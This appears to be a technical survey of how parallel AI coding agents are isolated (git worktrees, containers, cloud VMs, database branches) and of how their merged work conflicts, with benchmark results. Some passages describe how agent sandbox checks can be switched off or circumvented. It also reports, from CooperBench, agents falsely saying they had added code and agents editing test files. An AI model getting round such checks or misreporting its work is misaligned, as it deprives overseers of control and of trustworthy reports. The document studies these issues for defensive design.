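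The settings file with the 60-second limit fails this test if the program stores its longest possible wait in a variable, because the base version and the two variants each give a different wait.

No algorithm can always tell whether an edit changes what a program computes, so this one may treat a harmless edit as a change in behavior. It draws a graph of each program, with arrows from every statement to the statements that may use its result or whose execution depends on it. A statement's slice is everything that could affect its value, found by following the arrows backward. If the slice differs from the one in the base program, the algorithm assumes that the statement's behavior has changed. It then combines the slices for A's changes, B's changes and the behavior that all three versions share. Each changed statement must have the same slice in the combined graph as in the variant it came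 from. Finally, the algorithm turns the graph back into a program, which can be very slow in the worst case.

A slice is similar to a read set, except that the algorithm computes it from the code instead of recording what the programmer looked at. In one of the paper's examples, the base program adds up the numbers from 1 to 10. One variant also computes their product, and another adds a line that computes the mean from the sum. The algorithm can merge these two. A third variant adds an extra 1 to the sum at certain points in the loop, and the algorithm can't merge it with the variant that computes the mean, because the mean depends on the sum.

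Serializability would allow that last merge, because the dependency runs in only one direction. A programmer who wanted the mean computed from whatever the sum turned out to be would probably allow it too. The noninterference criterion preserves exactly what each variant computed, even when its author intended something else.

In return, the algorithm guarantees, as Git cannot, that any merged program it produces keeps every changed value and every shared value, from any starting state on which the base program and both variants finish running. But the proof covers only a miniature language with simple variables, assignments, conditions and loops, and no functions or lists. The method also needs an editor that gives each statement a permanent tag, so that the algorithm can recognize it in all three versions.

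The 1989 algorithm also rejects many harmless merges. *A Program Integration Algorithm that Accommodates Semantics-Preserving Transformations*, by Yang, Horwitz and Reps, gives an example in which one variant computes the same value in a new way and the other adds code that uses the value. The 1989 algorithm reports interference. Programmers would see this false alarm often, because they constantly tidy up code that their colleagues are building on. The later paper presents an algorithm that can recognize some of these rewrites as harmless.

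SafeMerge, a program by Sousa and colleagues, checks merges made by other tools. It takes the base version, both variants and a proposed merge, and tries to prove that the merge follows essentially the same rule for every output. The proof must hold for every input on which all four versions finish. The merge that adds 1 twice fails because both variants return the same corrected value and the merge returns a different one. Code that has lost both permission checks also fails, because the base version and both variants refuse the ordinary user.

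To keep the proof manageable, SafeMerge works out only which variables affect which others for most of the code that all four versions share. It analyzes the edited parts in detail, considering all four versions together. In a real merge from RxJava, a Java library, one branch had moved an assignment out of a loop and the other had added a condition inside it. SafeMerge automatically proved the merge correct.

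The researchers tested the verification tool on 52 real merges from GitHub. It verified 39 of them (75 percent) and found eleven genuine violations, some of which textual merge tools had missed. For the other two merges, it neither gave a proof nor found a real problem. This is a good result for such a tool, but 52 merges are too few to show how often merges go wrong.

Verified merging has not become standard practice, and none of the strategies in Git's manual compares what programs compute. The papers suggest several reasons. As Horwitz and colleagues acknowledge, a text merge works on any text file, including documentation and data, while a proof needs a precise model of the programming language. Large projects often use several languages and depend on outside services that no one has modeled. The criterion can also reject a merge that the programmers might want, as in the example of the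 sum and the mean. Rerunning the existing tests on the merged code is easier, but it checks only the cases those tests cover.

### A merge function for each kind of data

Programmers can specify in advance how to combine two changes, rather than prove the merge correct afterward. Concurrent revisions, a programming model that Burckhardt and colleagues published in 2010, works this way. Overbeek (2019), in *Formalizing Determinacy of Concurrent Revisions*, describes the model and checks its central proof with the proof assistant Isabelle.

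The design imitates Git. A running process can fork a second one, which receives a snapshot of its data, and can later join it, which merges the second process's changes into its own. If only one of them wrote an item, that value stands. If both did, the model calls a merge function that depends on the item's declared type. Two standard types are:

```
Versioned:     f(original, ours, theirs) = theirs
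Cumulative:    f(original, ours, theirs) = ours + theirs - original
```

"Theirs" is the value from the process that is joining back in. Cumulative merging suits counters. For the two branches that each raised a number from 5 to 6, it gives the correct result, 6 + 6 - 5 = 7.

The model also tracks which items each process wrote, so a revert counts as a write even though it restores the original value. In the case from Git's manual, if branch B is the one joining back in, Versioned keeps B's value of 1. Cumulative would give 2 + 1 - 1 = 2, which is right for a counter but wrong for a setting, so the programmer has to know which one the number is.

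Under the theorem that Overbeek checked, a program's result never depends on the timing of its processes. The theorem assumes that no process does anything random that affects the result, and that no one joins the same process twice. Coding agents violate the first assumption because they can write different code each time they attempt the same task.

Even with reliable processes, the merge function runs only when both sides wrote the same item. It would not have prevented the 100-second wait, because the two agents changed different settings.

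Git allows something similar for individual files through merge drivers, which are programs a project supplies to merge files of a certain type. For example, a driver could combine the two delivery lists into `[DE, FR, IT]`. Writing one for the body of a function is much harder, because the right combination depends on what the code is for.

### Do worktrees move conflicts to merge time?

Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, recommend a separate worktree for every agent. They argue that in a shared directory, one agent can overwrite a file while another is editing it, without either noticing. They say worktrees move such conflicts to merge time, "where standard tooling detects and surfaces them". The paper is a conceptual analysis based mainly on practitioner reports, and it does not test this claim.

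The claim is true of overwritten files and most textual conflicts. Two agents with separate worktrees cannot accidentally save over each other's copy of a file, and if they change the same line in different ways, Git will stop the merge. The exceptions are cases where Git detects only one change, as with the lost revert and the identical edits to a counter. An automatic option such as `-X ours` also resolves conflicts without showing them to anyone.

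Whether the claim holds for build conflicts depends on what counts as standard tooling. Git does not detect them, but a compiler will if someone runs it on the merged code. If that code compiles, a semantic conflict in it goes undetected unless a test happens to cover it or a reviewer notices it.

The paper's example is safer than most parallel work. Three agents each write a version of the same feature, and the team compares them. If the team picks one and discards the others, the versions never have to work together. But the paper also suggests combining several versions into one solution, and then code from different versions does have to work together.

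Separate worktrees can hide test failures that would reveal a semantic conflict. Díaz and colleagues criticize shared directories because an agent's tests can fail for reasons unrelated to its own task, but such a failure is sometimes the only sign of a semantic conflict. The two agents that removed the permission checks worked in separate worktrees, and the test passed for both. If they had shared a directory, it would have failed for whichever agent ran it last.

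## What worktrees, containers, virtual machines and database branches keep separate

The two agents that removed the permission checks passed their test because it depended only on code, and each worktree had its own copy. Many tests also need a running web server, a database or a set of installed packages. Parallel agents may share these or have separate copies, depending on the kind of workspace and sometimes on a single setting.

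### Two writers and one index

A worktree has its own files, its own record of the current commit and branch, and its own index, where Git assembles the next commit. The command `git add` copies a file into the index, and `git commit` stores whatever the index contains, no matter who put it there.

Mikhalev (2026), in *Git Worktrees for Parallel AI Agents*, tested what happens when two writers share an index. The writers were scripts, not AI agents, because the problem takes thousands of attempts to measure. Both started at the same moment in a new repository. In each round, each script created 20 files in its own folder and added and committed them one at a time. In one run, the scripts paused for 200 milliseconds between `git add` and `git commit`. If a command failed because the other script had locked the index, the script tried again, up to ten times. With both scripts in one directory,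 the results were:

| | 10 rounds, no pause | 10 rounds, 200 ms pause | 50 rounds, no pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to commit a file | 400 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Commits made | 382 | 333 | 1,876 |
| Commits containing the other script's file | 19 | 333 | 125 |
| Files the other script had already committed | 18 | 67 | 120 |
| Files missing from every commit | 0 | 0 | 4 |

When each script had its own worktree, every attempt produced a commit, no commit contained the other script's file, and no file went missing.

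The scripts never edited the same file, so nothing would have looked wrong in either script's own folder. They interfered when one script committed after the other had added a file but not yet committed it. With the pause, this happened every time. In the longest run, seven commits also had the other script's message, so the history was wrong about who had done what. Even at the weak read committed level, databases prevent one writer's commit from publishing another writer's unfinished work, as happened here.

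The test is good evidence that a private index removes the problem, but weaker evidence of how often real agents would run into it without one. An agent that runs `git add` and `git commit` as separate commands probably leaves more than 200 milliseconds between them, because the model has to write the second command. But agents often run both on one line, and they commit far less often than these scripts did.

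### What worktrees have in common

Worktrees share most of the rest of the repository. Git's *Add a place for (not) sharing stuff between worktrees*, a change to the manual, gives the general rule that all worktrees share any name that starts with `refs/`. These names include branches, tags and the stash, which is a list of edits set aside for later. Git makes a few exceptions, such as the markers it uses when searching for the commit that introduced a bug. Worktrees also use the same configuration file by default and the same hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as just before a commit.

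Worktrees also share stored commits. Coder's *Worktree Runtime*, the documentation for a tool that runs agents in worktrees, states that a commit in one worktree is immediately visible in all the others.

Other agents' work doesn't change an agent's files, but it can change what the agent sees in the repository. If an agent searches other branches for an example, it may find another agent's unmerged commit and build on it. In database terms, this is reading uncommitted data. If the team later rejects the other branch, the agent's work will depend on code that never reached main.

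All worktrees of a repository share a record whose name also starts with `refs/`. It stores where main stood on the server at the last fetch. When one agent's fetch updates this record, another agent that compares its work with main before and after the fetch will get two different lists of changes, although nobody has touched its files.

The shared stash and configuration cause simpler accidents. An agent that stashes some edits and later restores the newest entry may get another agent's edits. If an agent sets its own name as the commit author in the repository's configuration, it changes the author for every agent that uses that setting.

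An agent that can change the shared hooks or configuration can also affect what happens in other worktrees, because hooks are programs and the configuration can name other programs for Git to run. When Claude Code creates a worktree, it skips the file-conversion programs in the repository's own configuration because, Anthropic says, anything able to write to the repository, including Claude, could have put them there.

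Claude Code also normally shares approved commands across worktrees, without needing a script like the one in pnpm's guide. If a developer permanently approves a command in one worktree, Claude Code saves the approval in the repository's original directory, known as the main checkout. The approval then applies in every worktree and remains after the developer deletes the one where they gave it.

An agent's instructions can come from a different version of the project than the code it edits. Claude Code can start subagents, helpers that each take part of a task, in their own worktrees. A subagent gets its initial instruction files from the main conversation, not from its own worktree. If the worktree's branch has newer instructions, the subagent may edit the new code while following the old rules.

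Git doesn't control the rest of the computer, so agents in separate worktrees still share its processor, temporary folders and network ports, the numbered addresses where programs receive connections. Suppose the agent editing `projects.py` tries to start a web server for its test on port 8000, but the other agent's server is already using that port. The new server fails to start, and the test's delete request goes to the other agent's server. The test would then pass even if the first agent had removed every check from its own copy.

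### Checks, and settings that switch them off

An agent can also leave its worktree, because the worktree is only a folder. Claude Code has four checks to prevent this. It refuses to edit files in the main checkout, to run commands from there, or to run Git commands that would act on it. It also refuses any command written so indirectly that it can't tell where Git might run.

These checks look at file paths and the text of commands. According to Anthropic, none of them tracks which files a command writes, so an ordinary program can still change the main checkout unless the developer's permission or sandbox settings prevent it. Anthropic's promise that edits in one session never touch files in another is therefore too strong.

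When Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs on a developer's machine, it uses the operating system to restrict what commands can do. By default, commands have no network access and can write only to the workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex also makes the Git directory read-only, even if the workspace is a worktree and that directory is elsewhere. An agent inside the sandbox therefore cannot change the branches, configuration or hooks that worktrees share. But the workspace includes temporary folders such as `/tmp`, which two sessions on the same machine may share.

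Each product can also run without these protections. Codex has an option that turns off both the sandbox and approval requests, though OpenAI does not recommend using it. Claude Code normally stops a background session from editing the main checkout until the session enters a worktree, but a developer can remove that requirement by setting `worktree.bgIsolation` to `"none"`.

*KISS Sorcar* describes an assistant that automatically works without a worktree when there is no repository, when the repository has no commit to start from, or when the checked-out commit isn't the tip of a named branch. The paper presents this fallback as a convenience, since the assistant never fails because of the state of Git. However, two tasks that start under these conditions will edit the same files.

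Resuming an old session can have a similar effect. If someone has deleted the session's worktree, Claude Code resumes in the directory where the user launched it and tells the user that the worktree is gone. In automated runs, some other worktree problems make Claude Code stop, clear its record of the session's worktree, and report this in the error message. The next attempt to resume continues in the current directory, without a worktree. A script that retries after every error could therefore turn an isolated session into an ordinary one.

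### What an agent starts with

A developer's folder usually contains things that aren't in the latest commit, such as unfinished edits and files that Git ignores, like a `.env` file with passwords and service addresses. A new worktree contains neither, so each tool needs a rule for what to copy.

By default, Claude Code starts from main and leaves out the developer's unfinished edits. A setting lets it start from the developer's latest local commit instead, which may contain work that nobody else has seen. Cursor, an AI code editor, also leaves out unfinished edits when a developer moves a task from a laptop to a cloud agent. According to Cursor's *Cloud Agents*, the agent starts from a clean copy of the repository on the server.

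*KISS Sorcar* copies the user's unfinished edits into the worktree and commits them there as a baseline, so the agent sees the same code as the user. When the task ends, it applies only the changes made after that baseline, so the user's edits don't go in with the agent's. If the user has abandoned those edits in the meantime, the agent's changes arrive without the code they were written for. A database would not let one transaction rely on another's uncommitted writes.

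Claude Code can also copy ignored files if the project lists them in a `.worktreeinclude` file. Each agent then has its own `.env` file, copied when Claude Code made the worktree. But if that file contains the address and password of a test database, every copy still points to the same database.

### What containers and virtual machines add

A container gives an agent its own processes, ports, temporary files and installed software. Two agents can each run a server on port 8000, and one can upgrade a library without changing the version the other is testing with. A virtual machine separates the same things and is harder to escape, but a container already prevents most accidents between agents that aren't trying to escape.

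Developers often make exceptions to a container's isolation, usually by mounting a folder. A mounted folder belongs to the host machine but also appears inside the container, and any change to it takes effect in both places. Mounting the project folder lets a developer see an agent's edits in an editor as they happen. Mounting a folder of downloaded packages saves time, and mounting credentials lets the agent use the developer's accounts. If two containers mount the same project folder, their agents share its files and index, as Mikhalev's scripts did in one directory.

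Even a strong outer boundary does not protect what the developer has put inside it. OpenAI's example container for Codex keeps the command history and Codex's settings in mounts that outlast the container. OpenAI warns that if someone turns off Codex's own sandbox inside the container, a malicious project could steal anything available there, including Codex's credentials.

Docker offers sandboxes for agents on the developer's machine and in the cloud. A cloud sandbox cannot mount a folder from the developer's machine, and it keeps its state separate from local sandboxes. Moving to the cloud therefore removes one common way for workspaces to overlap, but agents can still share accounts and services.

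### How cloud agents set up their workspaces

The main cloud agents all start with a copy of the repository on a machine other than the developer's. Claude Code gives each cloud session a new virtual machine, and Cursor's *Security overview* describes the same arrangement. Codex uses a container that OpenAI manages. GitHub's Copilot agent runs on GitHub Actions, the service that also runs many projects' tests, and Google's Jules uses a new virtual machine for every task. Each agent has private files, processes and ports. The products differ more in how old the installed software may be, which secrets the agent can read and what it can reach over the network.

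Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* says that Claude Code runs a setup script in an environment's first session, and Anthropic then saves a snapshot of the disk. Later sessions start from that snapshot, so they have the installed packages but no programs already running. Anthropic rebuilds the snapshot after about seven days, or sooner if someone changes the script or the list of allowed websites.

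A new session can therefore combine today's code with packages from last week. If a colleague has just merged a change that needs a newer library, the agent may test against the old one unless something in the project updates it when the session starts. Cursor has a similar arrangement, in which an install script runs while the environment is prepared, before any agent starts, according to its *Cloud Environment Setup*. The parts of either workspace can come from different moments, so neither is a snapshot in the strict database sense.

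The products differ most in how they handle secrets. In Codex's cloud version, secrets are available only while a setup script prepares the container. OpenAI removes them before the agent starts, so the agent cannot read them even if someone tricks it into trying. Cursor's virtual machines contain the code and any secrets the developer has configured, and they have network access. A project's developers can also configure secrets for Copilot.

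Claude Code copies an environment's settings into each session when the session starts, so later edits don't affect sessions already running. Anyone who uses the environment can read these settings, and there is no separate store for secrets, so Anthropic advises developers not to put passwords or keys there. For GitHub, a program outside the virtual machine adds the real credentials to each request and lets the session push only to its current working branch. The agent can therefore use the developer's GitHub account without holding the developer's password or token.

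Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* describes restrictions on the agent, including read-only access to the repository, a firewall, and limits on the branches it can create and push to. However, an organization can run the agent on its own machines, according to GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment*. The organization's setup then determines what those machines can reach and what remains on them afterward.

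Network access also varies widely. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex allows full internet access during setup, then turns it off for the agent unless the developer enables it. By default, Claude Code allows access only to a fixed list of sites, mostly package registries, code hosts and cloud platforms. Jules has internet access.

The table below compares the usual arrangements. "Private" means only this agent's work changes the resource. "Frozen" means the agent has a copy made when it started or earlier, and later changes elsewhere do not reach it. "Live" means everyone shares the resource and sees changes immediately. Mounting a folder in a container makes that folder "live", regardless of its entry in the table.

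| Resource | Worktree | Container with its own clone | Cloud virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files, index, current commit | Private | Private | Private |
| Branches and tags | Live | Frozen until the next fetch | Frozen until the next fetch |
| Stash, Git configuration, hooks | Live | Private | Private |
| Processes, ports, temporary folders | Live | Private | Private |
| Packages in the project folder | Private | Private | Private |
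| Other installed software | Live | Frozen in the container's image | Frozen in the disk snapshot |
| Copied passwords and settings | Frozen | Frozen | Frozen |
| Database on the same machine | Live | Private if it runs in the container | Private |
| Hosted test database | Live | Live | Live |
| Agent's own branch of a hosted database | Frozen, then private | Frozen, then private | Frozen, then private |
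| Outside accounts and services | Live | Live | Live |

A virtual machine separates the most, but it isolates hosted data and outside services no better than the other options in the table. An agent that works with a database needs a private copy of the data as well as the code.

### Sharing a test database

Claude Code's cloud machines come with the databases PostgreSQL and Redis, which a session can start. Anything the agent does in these databases stays in its own virtual machine. But they start empty, and many teams prefer to test against a hosted database that already contains realistic data.

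Two agents might share a hosted test database. One is adding discounts to an online shop and creates a table called `discounts`. The other is building a page that summarizes prices, and it finds the new table in the database and uses it. Its tests pass, and someone merges its branch. The team then rejects the first agent's branch, so nobody creates the table in the live database, and the price page fails there.

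Git could not have detected this, because the second agent's dependence on the first was never in the repository. Even if the agents had worked in separate virtual machines, each with a private copy of the code, the second agent would still have read the first's unfinished change through the database.

Agents are likely to explore such a database. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 attempts by OpenAI's o3 model to answer questions that needed data from two databases. The agent typically explored the tables and sample records, then looked at statistics for particular columns, before writing most of its queries. It made about 13 queries per attempt on average. This exploration could turn up a table left behind by another agent.

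### Branches for data

Some databases now offer branches, which work much like Git's. Each branch starts with the data as it stood at one moment, and later changes on the branch do not affect the original. If each agent in the example had its own branch, the second agent would not have seen the `discounts` table.

Copying an entire database for every agent would take too much time and storage. Most of these database branching systems therefore use copy-on-write, where a new branch refers to the existing data and stores only what changes. Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL, keeps a log of every change and marks the point where a branch begins. Branches share the log up to that point and continue separately after it (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026, *BRANCHBENCH*). Liu and colleagues describe the goal as branches that are logically separate but may physically overlap.

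The paper also reports that agents at Neon created 20 times as many branches as people did and rolled back changes 50 times as often. It does not say how the branches and rollbacks were counted, so the ratios are only a rough guide. They fit the way agents work, though, since an agent can try several versions of a change and discard all but one.

In an example from Ang and colleagues, an agent has to sort a shop's customers into loyalty tiers. It makes a branch and adds a `tier` column, then makes a second branch from the first and fills in the column from the customers' past payments. Almost everyone ends up in the lowest tier, so the agent makes a third branch from the first and tries new thresholds. This time the tests pass, so the third branch merges into main and the agent deletes the others.

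An ordinary transaction could undo the failed attempt, but Ang and colleagues argue that transactions suit this work poorly. Databases are designed for short transactions, and one that stays open for hours forces the database to keep old record versions it would otherwise delete. Transactions also have no lasting names, and an agent cannot keep several alternatives open within a single transaction to compare them.

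Many systems cannot perform the merge, the last step of the example. Ang and colleagues compared Neon, Dolt, Tiger Data, Xata and two methods built into PostgreSQL. Neon cannot merge, and neither can PostgreSQL's method of cloning the database's files. The paper is less clear about Tiger Data and Xata. Ang and colleagues list both as supporting merging in their feature comparison, but write in the text that only Dolt offers merging and comparison as full features.

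Without a merge, someone has to repeat the successful changes on the main database. This is routine for the new column, because teams usually store such changes in the repository as migrations, scripts that alter the structure of a database. The script goes through Git with the rest of the code, and the team later runs it on the live database. Filling in the tiers again takes longer, but the second run uses the customers' latest payments, much as a restarted transaction reads fresh data.

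A merge in Dolt would instead bring in the tiers that the agent calculated on its branch. If a customer made a large payment while the agent was working, the payment and the tier would merge cleanly because they are in different columns, but the tier would still be based on the old total. In this case, working without a merge is slower but gives a more up-to-date result.

Speed also affects which system a team chooses. Dolt was the only one that Ang and colleagues rated fully capable of running their software development workload, in which five agents each take 20 steps. It created branches almost instantly, but its reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Neon's reads stayed fast, but it took 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch to one. No system completed all five of the paper's workloads within two hours.

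Every branch in the benchmark belongs to a single task, and nobody else uses the database during that task. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent can explore alternatives, but leaves out the harder question of whether a finished branch is still compatible with a main database that other agents or customers have changed.

### A merge as the end of a transaction

Bauplan, a lakehouse for processing large amounts of data, combines data branches with restrictions on what code can reach. A lakehouse keeps tables as files in cloud storage and lets programs in several languages process them. Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco (2026) describe Bauplan's design in *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse*. Two of the three work for the company that makes it, and the paper presents an argument and a working example but no measurements.

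A typical lakehouse job is a pipeline, a series of steps that each read some tables and write another. Existing systems usually protect one table at a time. Suppose a pipeline updates table A, then fails before using it to update table B. The update to A was complete and correct, but the main branch now has a new A and an old B, and anyone who combines them gets a result that was never true.

Bauplan treats the whole pipeline as one transaction:

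1. It opens a temporary branch of the data.
2. It reads the source tables and runs each step of the pipeline.
3. It writes all the results to the temporary branch.
4. If every step succeeds, it merges the branch into main, so that both tables change at once. If a step fails, it leaves main alone and keeps the branch open for someone to inspect.

Each step runs in its own container without internet access. The agent names the tables to read or write, and the platform reads and writes them. The platform must also approve any package an agent installs. This design combines containment with transaction isolation. Because the code cannot contact anything outside, the merge is almost the only way its work can have an effect.

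In the paper's example, an agent repairs a failed pipeline on a branch. A program written by an engineer checks the result, and the engineer then decides whether to merge it. The live data does not change before that decision.

The design guarantees that all of a pipeline's changes appear together or not at all, which is a different property from serializability. For example, a pipeline might read a price table that another pipeline replaces before the first one merges. The paper says that Bauplan resolves conflicts between branches at merge, but not which changes count as conflicts or whether the platform checks what a pipeline has read. If it compares only the tables each pipeline wrote, it would allow write skew, as Git does.

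### Effects that never reach a merge

Bauplan can hold back an agent's effects because they are all changes to tables. Kung and Robinson's optimistic method depends on the same condition, because a transaction writes only to local copies until it passes validation. But when an agent sends an email, charges a card or posts a message, there is no local copy, so the effect occurs immediately, before anyone has reviewed or merged the agent's code.

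Running the task again can make things worse if the first attempt had effects outside the workspace. A database restarts a failed transaction on the assumption that the first attempt changed nothing. But if an agent emails customers, finds that its branch conflicts with main and starts over, the customers may get the email twice.

A virtual machine prevents such effects only if its network settings do, and those settings often block less than their names suggest. Under "None", Claude Code's strictest network setting for cloud sessions, a session can still use GitHub through the separate program that holds the credentials. It can also use any connectors (links to outside services such as chat or project management tools) that the developer has enabled, because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers rather than the session's own network. Anthropic recommends removing any connectors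 that a session does not need.

Cursor lets its cloud agents reach databases and third-party services through tools that a team has connected. GitHub acknowledges that Copilot's firewall does not cover every process in its environment. Codex always asks for approval before it uses a connected tool for an action that the tool declares destructive, but it may not ask if the tool doesn't declare a destructive action as such.

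Separate workspaces do little to protect systems that agents reach with shared credentials. Two agents in separate virtual machines may each have a copy of the same password, but both copies give access to the same live account. If one agent uses it to delete a column from the company's customer database, the column disappears for the other agent and for every customer, and closing the first agent's pull request does not restore it.

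## Controlled experiments with agents working in parallel

To measure how often code written in separate workspaces breaks when merged, researchers give agents related tasks, keep them apart while they work, and test the merged code. Documentation and direct tests can show which files, databases and accounts two agents share, but not how often their merged code fails. The reported failure rates range from about one in a thousand runs to nearly all of them, depending mostly on how the researchers chose the tasks.

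### Tests that pass alone and fail together

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, built a benchmark named STALE to count semantic conflicts. They run the same tests three times: on agent A's changes alone, on agent B's changes alone, and on the merged code. If F_A, F_B and F_AB are the sets of tests that fail each time, the interference count is the size of this set:

```
F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B)
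```

The metric is the number of tests that pass with each agent's changes alone but fail when both sets of changes are combined. One mistake can make several tests fail, so the researchers also record whether the number is above zero.

Their opening example is a program that looks up prices in a database. Agent A adds a cache, so that the program doesn't have to query the database every time, and agent B adds a way to change many prices at once. With the names changed, the code looks like this:

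```
# Agent A
def get_price(item):
    if item not in cache:
        cache[item] = database[item]
    return cache[item]

def update_price(item, price):
    database[item] = price
    cache.pop(item, None)       # forget the old price

# Agent B
def bulk_update(new_prices):
    database.update(new_prices)
```

Suppose an item costs 100, and a customer's lookup stores that price in the cache. B's function then lowers the price to 80 in the database but doesn't update the cache, so the next customer still sees 100. Git merges the two changes cleanly, and each works on its own. This is write skew, because A assumed that only `update_price` changes prices, and B assumed there was no cache.

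To produce such failures on purpose, Xia and colleagues took 12 small functions from Django, a Python web framework. A script renames one of the functions, adds a required argument to it, or wraps its result in another object. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, writes code that uses the function as it was before the change. In one task, the script renames `phone2numeric`, which turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The agent writes a function that strips spaces and hyphens and then calls `phone2numeric`. After a clean merge, the call fails because the old name no longer exists.

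The experiment tested three kinds of change with three attempts at each, for a total of 108 runs, and 105 of them (97 percent) showed interference. A high rate was almost inevitable because the agent has to call the function and the script always breaks it. The experiment shows that this interference can happen in real code and that a clean merge does not prevent it.

The researchers also looked for interference in Django's own history. From 685 merged pull requests, they formed 4,262 pairs that had edited at least one file in common. For each pair they looked for a starting commit from which both tasks still made sense, and they kept only pairs whose original changes merged cleanly. That left 417 pairs. An AI model then did the two tasks in each pair separately, for 834 runs. Only one run showed interference, in a single test.

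### A grading error that looked like interference

The first count for those pairs was much higher because of two grading mistakes. Some agents had edited the project's test files, which could stop the researchers from applying their hidden tests consistently. The researchers had also tested each agent's changes only on that agent's task, but tested the merged code on both tasks.

Suppose B's changes break one of A's tests on their own. The original procedure never ran that test on B's changes alone, so the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like a conflict between the two. Xia and colleagues fixed this by discarding the agents' edits to test files and running both sets of tests every time, which removed nearly all the apparent interference.

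A development team could easily make the same mistake. If agents run only the tests closest to the files they edited and the team runs the full set after merging, some of the new failures will come from one branch alone.

The 97 percent and 1 in 834 figures are compatible. The first applies when one change removes something the other calls, and the second comes largely from pull requests that Django's developers had already reviewed and merged. If early versions of two changes clashed, someone had probably fixed the problem before the merge. In one pair, the first pull request changed how programmers call the `as_sql` function, and the second added a method that calls it. The two worked together because the first change kept the old way of calling the function valid.

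The selection also removed many difficult cases. In one batch, it rejected about 36 percent of candidate pairs because their changes conflicted textually. Two pull requests can also edit the same file without depending on each other. A run could count as interference only if each agent had passed the tests for its own task. The paper doesn't report how many of the 834 met this condition, so the real denominator may be smaller.

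Neither rate measures how often agents' unreviewed changes interfere in everyday work. Xia and colleagues say that measuring this would require records of parallel agents' changes before anyone has reviewed or repaired them.

In a test of one remedy, GPT-5.5 received a short message describing the scripted change, and 89 of the 108 runs (82 percent) succeeded. The success rate was 93 percent among runs that merged cleanly, which implies that about 12 of the 19 failures were textual conflicts. These conflicts happened when the agent responded to the message by editing the shared function itself. Git reports textual conflicts, so those failures would at least be visible.

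The message was complete and accurate because the researchers generated it from the finished change. An agent still working could send only a plan or a partial draft, and the experiment did not test whether that would help.

### Two agents, two features

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let agents talk to each other throughout their work. The benchmark has 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents each add a different new feature to the same starting code. The features are compatible, since the researchers wrote and tested a version of the code with all of them. But they overlap by design, and in 77.3 percent of tasks the researchers' own separate solutions conflict.

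Each agent works in its own container and can send messages to the other agent, but cannot see its files. At the end, the researchers merge the two sets of changes. A small model fixes trivial conflicts such as differences in formatting. If other conflicts remain, both agents fail. Otherwise the merged code has to pass the tests for both features.

Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, with each agent building one of two features, succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often. The success rate is a less specific measure than STALE's score because it also counts unresolved textual conflicts as failures.

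The agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts but did not significantly improve success. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit and kept to the agreement, but never discussed the values their code should use. The researchers distinguish between coordinating where to edit and coordinating what to build, and the agents were much better at the former.

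Separate workspaces also prevented agents from verifying what their partners said. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later said it had done so, but the code was missing from the merged result. Its partner could not have known because it had no access to the branch. The researchers reviewed 50 failures by hand and attributed 32 percent to agents not doing what they had promised. They attributed another 42 percent to agents that had heard their partner's plan but ignored it.

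In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. The paper doesn't make clear whether each extra agent brought another feature. If it did, some decline would be inevitable because there was more to get right. But the decline was steeper than it would have been if every feature had the same independent chance of success, which would have given rates of about 57 percent with three agents and 47 percent with four.

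Khatua and colleagues added a comparison with people in a later version of the paper, presented at a conference in October 2026. Pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three, so splitting the work does not make the tasks impossible. The best models also failed about half the time on pairs where each agent could build its own feature alone, so weak programming does not explain all the failures.

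### Results with newer models

The models in that first experiment are now old. CooperBench (2026), the project's results site, reports a May 2026 rerun with GPT-5.5. A single agent succeeded on 56 percent of tasks, and two equal agents that could exchange work through a shared Git repository succeeded on 51 percent, a much smaller gap than before. The agent program and the access to Git also changed, so the results don't show whether these or the new model mattered most.

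A third arrangement, in which one agent led and the other assisted, reached 61 percent. The lead combined both sets of changes and reran the tests before submitting, which typically took over two minutes after the assistant had finished. The changes conflicted in 79 percent of these pairs, more often than with equal agents, but the lead resolved many of the conflicts. On a subset of 50 pairs with a simpler agent program, the lead-and-assistant team scored 58 percent and the single agent scored 56 percent. CooperBench describes this difference as within noise.

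Access to each other's branches caused a new problem. In 32 percent of the pairs of equal agents, both ended with identical code. According to the site, they had pulled in each other's work and settled on one feature, losing the other. Git reports no conflict between identical versions, so it would not flag the lost feature.

The gap has not narrowed for every newer model. *Relic* (2026), which presents a system for organizing agent teams, compares three arrangements on 47 pairs with Claude Opus 4.6. One agent completed 26, two equal agents in the standard setup again completed half as many (13), and two agents using Relic completed 28. Relic's lead over the single agent is too small to mean much.

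*CooperAgents* (CooperBench, June 2026) compared agents working in parallel with agents working in turn, using GPT-5.5 on 28 pairs. When agents split the work and merged their changes, 7 pairs lost a feature that a single agent had built. No pair lost one when each agent worked in its own container, starting from the previous agent's committed code.

Having agents work in turn, the serial order that databases try to reproduce, did not guarantee correct code either. In some pairs where the single agent had also failed, the second agent broke the first one's feature. The researchers therefore had the first agent leave a test that the second had to keep passing. This raised successes from 5 to 8 on 14 closely linked pairs, but successes fell from 9 to 8 on 14 others where the problem had not occurred. These results come from single runs on small samples.

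The same project tried to avoid conflicts by having an agent divide each task into separate regions of the code before anyone started. Twelve of the 14 merges still conflicted. No one knows exactly which code an agent will change until it has made the changes, so the planner can only guess where two tasks will overlap.

### Choosing which changes to merge

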